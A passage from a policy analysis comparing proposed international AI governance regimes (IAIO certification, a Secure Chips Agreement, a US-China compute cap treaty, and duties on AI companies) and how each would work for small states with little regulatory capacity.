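- any data centre with more than about 1,000 advanced chips, whose operator would have to account for the chips, turn away unlicensed developers and report customers who train frontier models.

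The thresholds fit together reasonably well, since 1,000 chips would need about 23 days to reach 10²⁴ operations.

Certified states would ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified states, and could also stop exporting chips and other AI inputs to those states. *International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification* (Harack 2024) distinguishes two versions. In the basic one, each government chooses whether to impose the restrictions. In the strong one, the IAIO certifies only states that have written the restrictions into their own law. Governments often leave it to others to punish rule-breakers, because they would lose trade and goodwill by doing it themselves. Under the strong version, the law would already require punishment, so governments would have to act together to avoid it.

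Some evidence supports tying rules to trade. Trager and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Steven Hoffman and others, which found that most treaties had not produced their intended effects and that those with trade or finance provisions were the most likely to succeed. Thailand's quick response to the ICAO warning fits this finding.

But under the strong version, withdrawing a certificate would close every participating market at once, so the IAIO would hesitate to do it to an important country. ICAO rarely issues warnings, even though they leave each government free to decide what to do. Trager and colleagues also concede that if one or a few large markets left the agreement, others might stop enforcing it. A milder first step, such as a public warning with a deadline, would probably be easier for the IAIO to use.

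The scope of the import ban is also hard to set. If it covered every product whose maker had used uncertified AI, a garment factory could lose its customers because its scheduling software came from the wrong country. If it covered only AI products, most low-capacity states would have nothing to lose because they export none, just as Thailand had little at stake in the American downgrade.

### Monitoring companies on a state's behalf

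The most useful part of the IAIO design for a low-capacity state is the option to ask the IAIO to directly monitor AI companies and data centres in its territory. The state would avoid the cost of setting up a technical agency, keeping it up to date and protecting the secrets it collected. Trager and colleagues expect this service to help some states win certification sooner. They cite Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, who said people would trust a lift less if the building's owner had inspected it.

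A low-capacity state could not easily buy the same service at home. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) describes the market around ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI within an organization. Almost all the recognized bodies that accredit certifiers are in richer countries, and so are the certifiers and the organizations they have certified. The standard covers an organization's procedures and documents, so a certificate is weak evidence of how the organization's AI systems behave.

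Without the IAIO's service, a small state would probably rely on foreign auditors whom the companies choose and pay. Shipping has the same problem with classification societies, which shipowners choose and pay. A company could not replace the IAIO with another auditor.

Even with monitoring, however, the state would still have to impose any penalty itself. Trager and colleagues cite ICAO's work in Kyrgyzstan as a model of international help, but the number of certified airlines there fell sharply only years later, when the government was trying to end the EU's ban on its airlines. An AI regulator might likewise put off acting on excellent reports from the IAIO.

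Many states also lack the laws they would need. According to the *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026), 78% of the AI frameworks that covered a given policy area in the Global South were not binding, compared with 42% in the Global North. Only nine of the 76 cases in which a country's rules became enforceable since the previous edition were in the Global South.

A state could make enforcement easier by writing into a data centre's licence that a bad IAIO report suspends the licence unless a minister publicly overrules it. The penalty would then take effect even if officials did nothing. This applies the logic of the strong version within one country, so it needs no agreement with other states.

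### Chips only for states with approved regulation

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes two linked institutions. An International AI Agency would set safeguards for frontier AI and check whether states followed them. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, participating states would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced chips to any state the agency had not found compliant. The agreement is modeled on the NPT, which restricts exports of nuclear material and equipment to states without IAEA safeguards.

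This design puts pressure on far fewer people than a ban on goods. Belfield and co-authors estimate that fewer than one in 400,000 chips would be covered, so the rules would not affect a garment factory. Few companies make the covered chips. Many steps in chip production have only one to three suppliers, compared with six to 59 for each of the sensitive items that nuclear exporters control. Khan could look for another workshop when one refused him, but a buyer of advanced chips has much less choice.

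Belfield expects the chip-producing states to refuse to supply a country that offers itself as a "compute haven", a term modelled on "tax haven". A haven could keep the chips it already had, but newer ones would soon outperform them.

The plan has four phases. First, chip companies would give each advanced chip a unique identity and report every transfer to a register. Belfield thinks the register could start with reports from only six companies. The chip companies would then keep a record of who was responsible for each chip, with random audits. Next, manufacturers would build controls into the chips. The suppliers would withhold chips from states outside the agency only in the last phase.

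Controls built into chips would help states that lack trained customs officers. For example, a server could check a chip's location without anyone in the host country inspecting it, by sending it an encrypted message and timing the reply. Signals travel about 200 km through optical fibre in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds cannot be more than about 200 km from the server. A chip could also need regular authorisation from abroad to keep working, so a state that seized a data centre, as Russia kept the airliners it had leased, would soon have little use for it. But these features take time to develop, and few governments would like to depend on chips that someone abroad could switch off.

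The host state would have more to do under this agreement than under the IAIO, because the agency would check the state's regulation but not carry it out. Belfield's model of domestic regulation includes risk assessments before large training runs, usage reports from data centres, and independent tests before release. A state with five technical staff could hardly qualify. It could still buy a few servers for its hospitals and universities, since the agreement covers only large quantities.

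The nuclear precedent supports making supply conditional, but it also shows that suppliers make exceptions for valuable customers. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting states formed in response to India's 1974 nuclear test, allowed its members to sell to India, which had never joined the NPT. The planned American nuclear deal with Saudi Arabia does not require an additional protocol. Belfield names Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates as large chip importers that might resent the agreement, and chip makers would not want to lose them as customers.

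The American chip rule of November 2026 has the mechanisms a Secure Chips Agreement would need, but BIS (2026), the export control agency, intends it to stop customers from evading existing chip restrictions. Malaysia would not get easier access to chips by supervising AI better, and an American company can build there however poorly Malaysia supervises it. To become a Secure Chips Agreement, the rule would have to base access on the host country's oversight as well as the companies' nationality.

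Belfield assumes that frontier training will keep needing more computing power, perhaps 10²⁹ operations and tens of millions of chips by 2030. He accepts that the case weakens if better algorithms reduce the need. Kaplan's figures for Anthropic's 2026 models give reason to doubt the assumption. If 100,000 chips are enough for frontier training, the agreement would have to cover many more buyers and countries than Belfield had in mind.

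### A cap led by the United States and China

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is a complete draft treaty with commentary by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit. They fear that AI better than humans at every cognitive task could kill everyone if built before researchers knew how to control it. Their draft would therefore stop frontier development, perhaps for decades, whereas the other designs would regulate it.

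| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No oversight |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve, and the developer may use only listed techniques |
| More than 10²⁴ | Banned |

The draft would also ban using more than 10²³ operations to further train an existing model. Owners of any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to keep them in a declared facility under continuous monitoring. They could still own the chips and use them to run existing models.

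A state that hosts such a facility would have to register its chips within 120 days, update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. It would also need an agency to stay in contact with researchers in restricted fields and punish those who broke the rules. But foreign inspectors would do most of the technical work, and the Executive Council, initially the United States and China, would pay the regular budget. A low-capacity state with no large clusters would have little to do beyond passing laws, staffing the agency and watching for people who buy up chips.

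This resembles the IAEA's small quantities protocol, but Scher and colleagues' draft keeps the right to inspect, whose absence was the worst fault of the protocol's original text. If the United States and China both agreed, a party would have to admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours. The draft allows up to 20 of these inspections in a country each year.

By default, parties would not sell AI chips to states outside the agreement. They would need authorisation to sell those states other advanced chips, which the draft defines broadly enough to include the main processors of modern phones. Outside states could still rent monitored computers in member states.

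The draft would let parties take "Protective Actions" against any state, member or not, if there were credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence. These include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and, as a last resort, military strikes. Other parties would promise not to retaliate. A state could not escape by withdrawing, because it would have to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large clusters.

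Military force is by far the strongest pressure in any of the designs, and it would affect states that cannot comply as well as those that refuse to. Scher and colleagues cite the June 2025 attacks on Iranian nuclear sites as one precedent. Iran then suspended cooperation with the IAEA. An attack may destroy equipment but also end the inspections that show what is left.

Scher and colleagues want the cap to apply everywhere because anyone outside it could catch up. They estimate that the leading Chinese company might catch up about six months into an American pause, and that somebody else might catch up a couple of years into a pause by both countries. Catching up would take engineers and many chips, so the greatest danger comes from capable states and companies outside the agreement. A low-capacity state would matter mainly as a place where those states and companies could work.

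The cap would also become less effective over time without a ban on research into better training methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. After a little over four years at that rate, 10²² operations would achieve what takes 10²⁴ now, because 3^4.2 is about 100. Two servers in an office cupboard could then do work that the treaty was written to prevent. Verifying the research ban would be harder than counting chips, since a few people with ordinary computers can try out an idea.

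The draft lets people keep running existing models, because the models of mid-2025 did not seem able to speed up AI research much by themselves. Scher and colleagues warn that more capable models would require more intrusive controls, covering use as well as training. Models have improved a great deal since then, so a treaty signed now would probably have to be harsher than the draft. They acknowledge that there is no political will even for the draft, and suggest working towards it in stages, starting with joint declarations and confidential information exchanges between the two countries.

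### Duties that follow the company

Governments can also regulate the companies that supply AI while asking almost nothing of the countries where the customers live. The EU's AI Act already does this for developers, and the American chip rule does it for exporters. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the chip rule will significantly increase scrutiny of sales to third-party data centres.

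Tests before release would extend this approach to the models themselves. *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Ryan, 2026) describes a June 2026 proposal by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Independent assessors would test models above a compute threshold for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block or withdraw a model that posed an unacceptable risk. If the United States adopted this, people in Malawi would get tested American models without Malawi having to do anything.

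The host state's failures matter much less in this design than in the others because the duty stays with the company. Violators in the ten-state example could choose who would inspect them, but here moving a data centre does not change the inspector. The company would have to move its headquarters, and Redwood Research gives good reasons to think an American frontier developer could not.

This gives the home government much the same role as a flag state, and the government could neglect it in the same way. If American or Chinese regulators supervise their companies badly, a low-capacity state cannot correct them. The approach also doesn't cover developers whose home government has no rules, and it loses most of its effect once a company has published a model's parameters.

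A cloud company that faces heavy penalties for serving the wrong customer may also drop every customer in a country whose company register it does not trust, much as Barclays closed the accounts of Somali money transfer firms. Trager and colleagues consider a related option, in which a leading state monitors companies on other states' territory, but warn that it would be controversial and could make an IAIO certificate less attractive.

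### Software does not pass through a port

An AI model can cross a border as a file, unlike an aircraft or a ship, and nobody can tell from a finished product which model helped design it. Trager and colleagues admit that their import ban would need new methods of control. They point to the Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies each company that handles timber because certified and uncertified planks look the same. They also mention digital marks that show where a file came from.

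Neither would stop someone who wanted to cheat. Timber companies seek certificates because customers pay more for certified wood, but a manufacturer with a cheap uncertified model has reason to hide it, and can delete a digital mark or never add one.

This objection seriously weakens the import half of certification. It matters less for the designs that control chips, which are physical objects, and for rules on closed models, which stay on their developers' computers. None of the designs can recall an open-weight model once it has been released, although the cap would stop developers from training more powerful ones.

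### Would the leading states accept an audit?

To protect the secrets of frontier developers and their governments, Trager and colleagues leave company inspections to national regulators, so the IAIO's assessors would not normally see a model's training methods. They also suggest reserving seats on the governing board for the states with the most advanced AI industries, as the IAEA does for the states most advanced in nuclear technology. ICAO's compulsory audits show that powerful governments will let foreigners examine their regulators, at least when their industry's secrets are not at stake.

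The leading states might fail such an audit today. The design assumes that they will adopt licensing or something similar, but neither the EU's AI Act nor the laws of California, South Korea and China described earlier require a licence to train a model. The IAIO would therefore have few members if it set strict standards. If it set loose ones, it would certify what governments already do, which is the shallow kind of agreement that Downs and colleagues warned about. A likely compromise would resemble nuclear safeguards, under which the five recognised nuclear-weapon states accept checks only on selected facilities.

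*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) suggests a milder regime, in which an international body would continuously assess how far each country participated in AI governance and complied with it, and violations would damage the country's reputation. One model for this is the World Trade Organization's regular review of members' trade policies.

Leading states would find a regime that relies on reputation alone easier to accept, but the record gives little reason to expect much from it. ICAO's audit scores have been public for years, yet states have hardly improved at resolving safety issues. Ship registers that profit from a reputation for lax oversight would have little reason to mind a poor rating.

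### Excluded states can go to other suppliers

A state that cannot get American chips or models can download a Chinese open-weight model and buy Chinese chips. The model costs nothing and comes without conditions on how the country regulates AI. Shadow fleet ships escape European port bans in much the same way, by using ports elsewhere.

This is a bigger problem for the Secure Chips Agreement than for the other proposals. Belfield thinks an agency of American allies is more likely than one that includes China, because of US-Chinese rivalry, Chinese objections to the existing chip controls, and fear of espionage. He replies that China is years, if not decades, from making its own advanced chips at the necessary scale. That may keep an excluded state from training frontier models, but it would not stop the state from running Chinese ones. Scher and colleagues avoid this problem by putting China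 on the Executive Council, but neither the US nor China now wants such an agreement.

States may also be able to choose between institutions. In July 2026, Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* argued for a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed the year before. If that organization and a Western-led IAIO both issued certificates, a state that failed one assessment could apply to the other, as a shipowner can register under another flag.

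Trager and colleagues suggest minimum rules for everyone and stricter standards among allies. This would work best if the minimum rules covered only dangers that both Washington and Beijing fear, such as AI help with biological weapons. Neither government would then have much reason to shelter a state that broke those rules.

### Safety conditions as a bar to technology

Under the NPT, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them. In return, they were promised access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the nuclear-weapon states committed to negotiating towards disarmament. Many governments think they have kept their side of this bargain better than the nuclear powers have. Belfield accepts that critics could make the same complaint about the chip agreement, which would divide the world into states that may have a powerful technology and states that may not, and could look arrogant.

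The way governments have made AI rules so far gives this complaint some support. Schwab and colleagues cite Chinasa Okolo and Mubarak Raji (2026), who document how international AI governance has marginalised the priorities of poorer countries. No country from South Asia, Southeast Asia or continental East Asia helped negotiate the Council of Europe's convention.

Leaving low-capacity states out is unwise as well as unfair. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) suggests that perhaps the strongest argument for including them is that a regime has to be global to work, because bad actors can move or hide their location. A government that had no part in writing a rule also has less reason to assign scarce staff to enforce it.

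The designs address the complaint to different degrees. Trager and colleagues want board seats for states without frontier AI, regional quotas for staff, and an organization that both shares safe technology and checks compliance. Belfield's agency would promote access and the sharing of benefits, as the IAEA does. Scher and colleagues offer members security and access to AI infrastructure but give them very little say, because their Executive Council could amend the treaty by itself and other parties could only make recommendations. This would be quicker than a vote of all the members, but it would probably strengthen the impression that two powers were keeping the technology for themselves.

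More representation would not by itself create more capacity. *From Maturity Models to Ground Truth* (2026) observes that a seat on a standards body closes an important gap for a government but does not show that it can enforce the standard at home. None of the three designs centres on payments like those developing countries received under the Montreal Protocol. A regime that paid regulators' salaries and offered cheap access to computing would look much less like a barrier to technology.

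### One small state under all four designs

Suppose a country of half a million people has three officials who work on AI. A foreign company has built a data centre there with 20,000 chips as fast as the H100, which use about 28 megawatts. A customer whose real owner nobody has checked rents half of them and starts to train a model without telling any authority. On the assumptions used earlier, the training run will reach 10²⁵ operations in 23 days.

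| Design | What the state must do | Who would probably notice | Who could stop the training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certification with IAIO monitoring | Pass a licensing law, invite the IAIO, act on its reports | The IAIO's monitors | The state, by suspending a licence |
| Secure Chips Agreement | Run its own licensing and collect usage reports | Its three officials, if the reports are honest | The state |
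| US-China cap | Register the chips and admit inspectors | Inspectors at the site | Inspectors, backed by the coalition |
| Duties on companies | Almost nothing | The data centre's operator | The operator, under orders from its home government |

Now suppose the government does nothing because the data centre provides a large part of its tax revenue. Under certification, the IAIO could withdraw its certificate, but that would almost certainly take longer than 23 days. The customer would leave with a finished model, and the country's exporters would bear the penalty. The Secure Chips Agreement would stop the next delivery of chips, but the existing ones would keep working, perhaps for years. Only the US-China cap and duties on the operator could stop the training without the government's help.

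Under company duties, the result depends on who owns the data centre and who rents it. An American operator would have to obey American law, but the November 2026 chip rule would not limit training by, for instance, a Brazilian customer. The EU's duties would apply only if the customer later put the model on the European market. Today the training might therefore break no safety rule anywhere. For this approach to work, the home countries of cloud companies would have to require them to identify their customers and report large training runs, whatever the customer's nationality.

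These duties would combine well with IAIO monitoring. The operator could cut off the customer within hours, and the IAIO could check that the operator was not ignoring violations. The suppliers could still threaten to withhold chips from a host that repeatedly obstructed them.

The host government would still need a law allowing it to close an account, an accurate record of who owns each company, and an official with authority to give the order. A staff of three could handle this if their minister allowed it.
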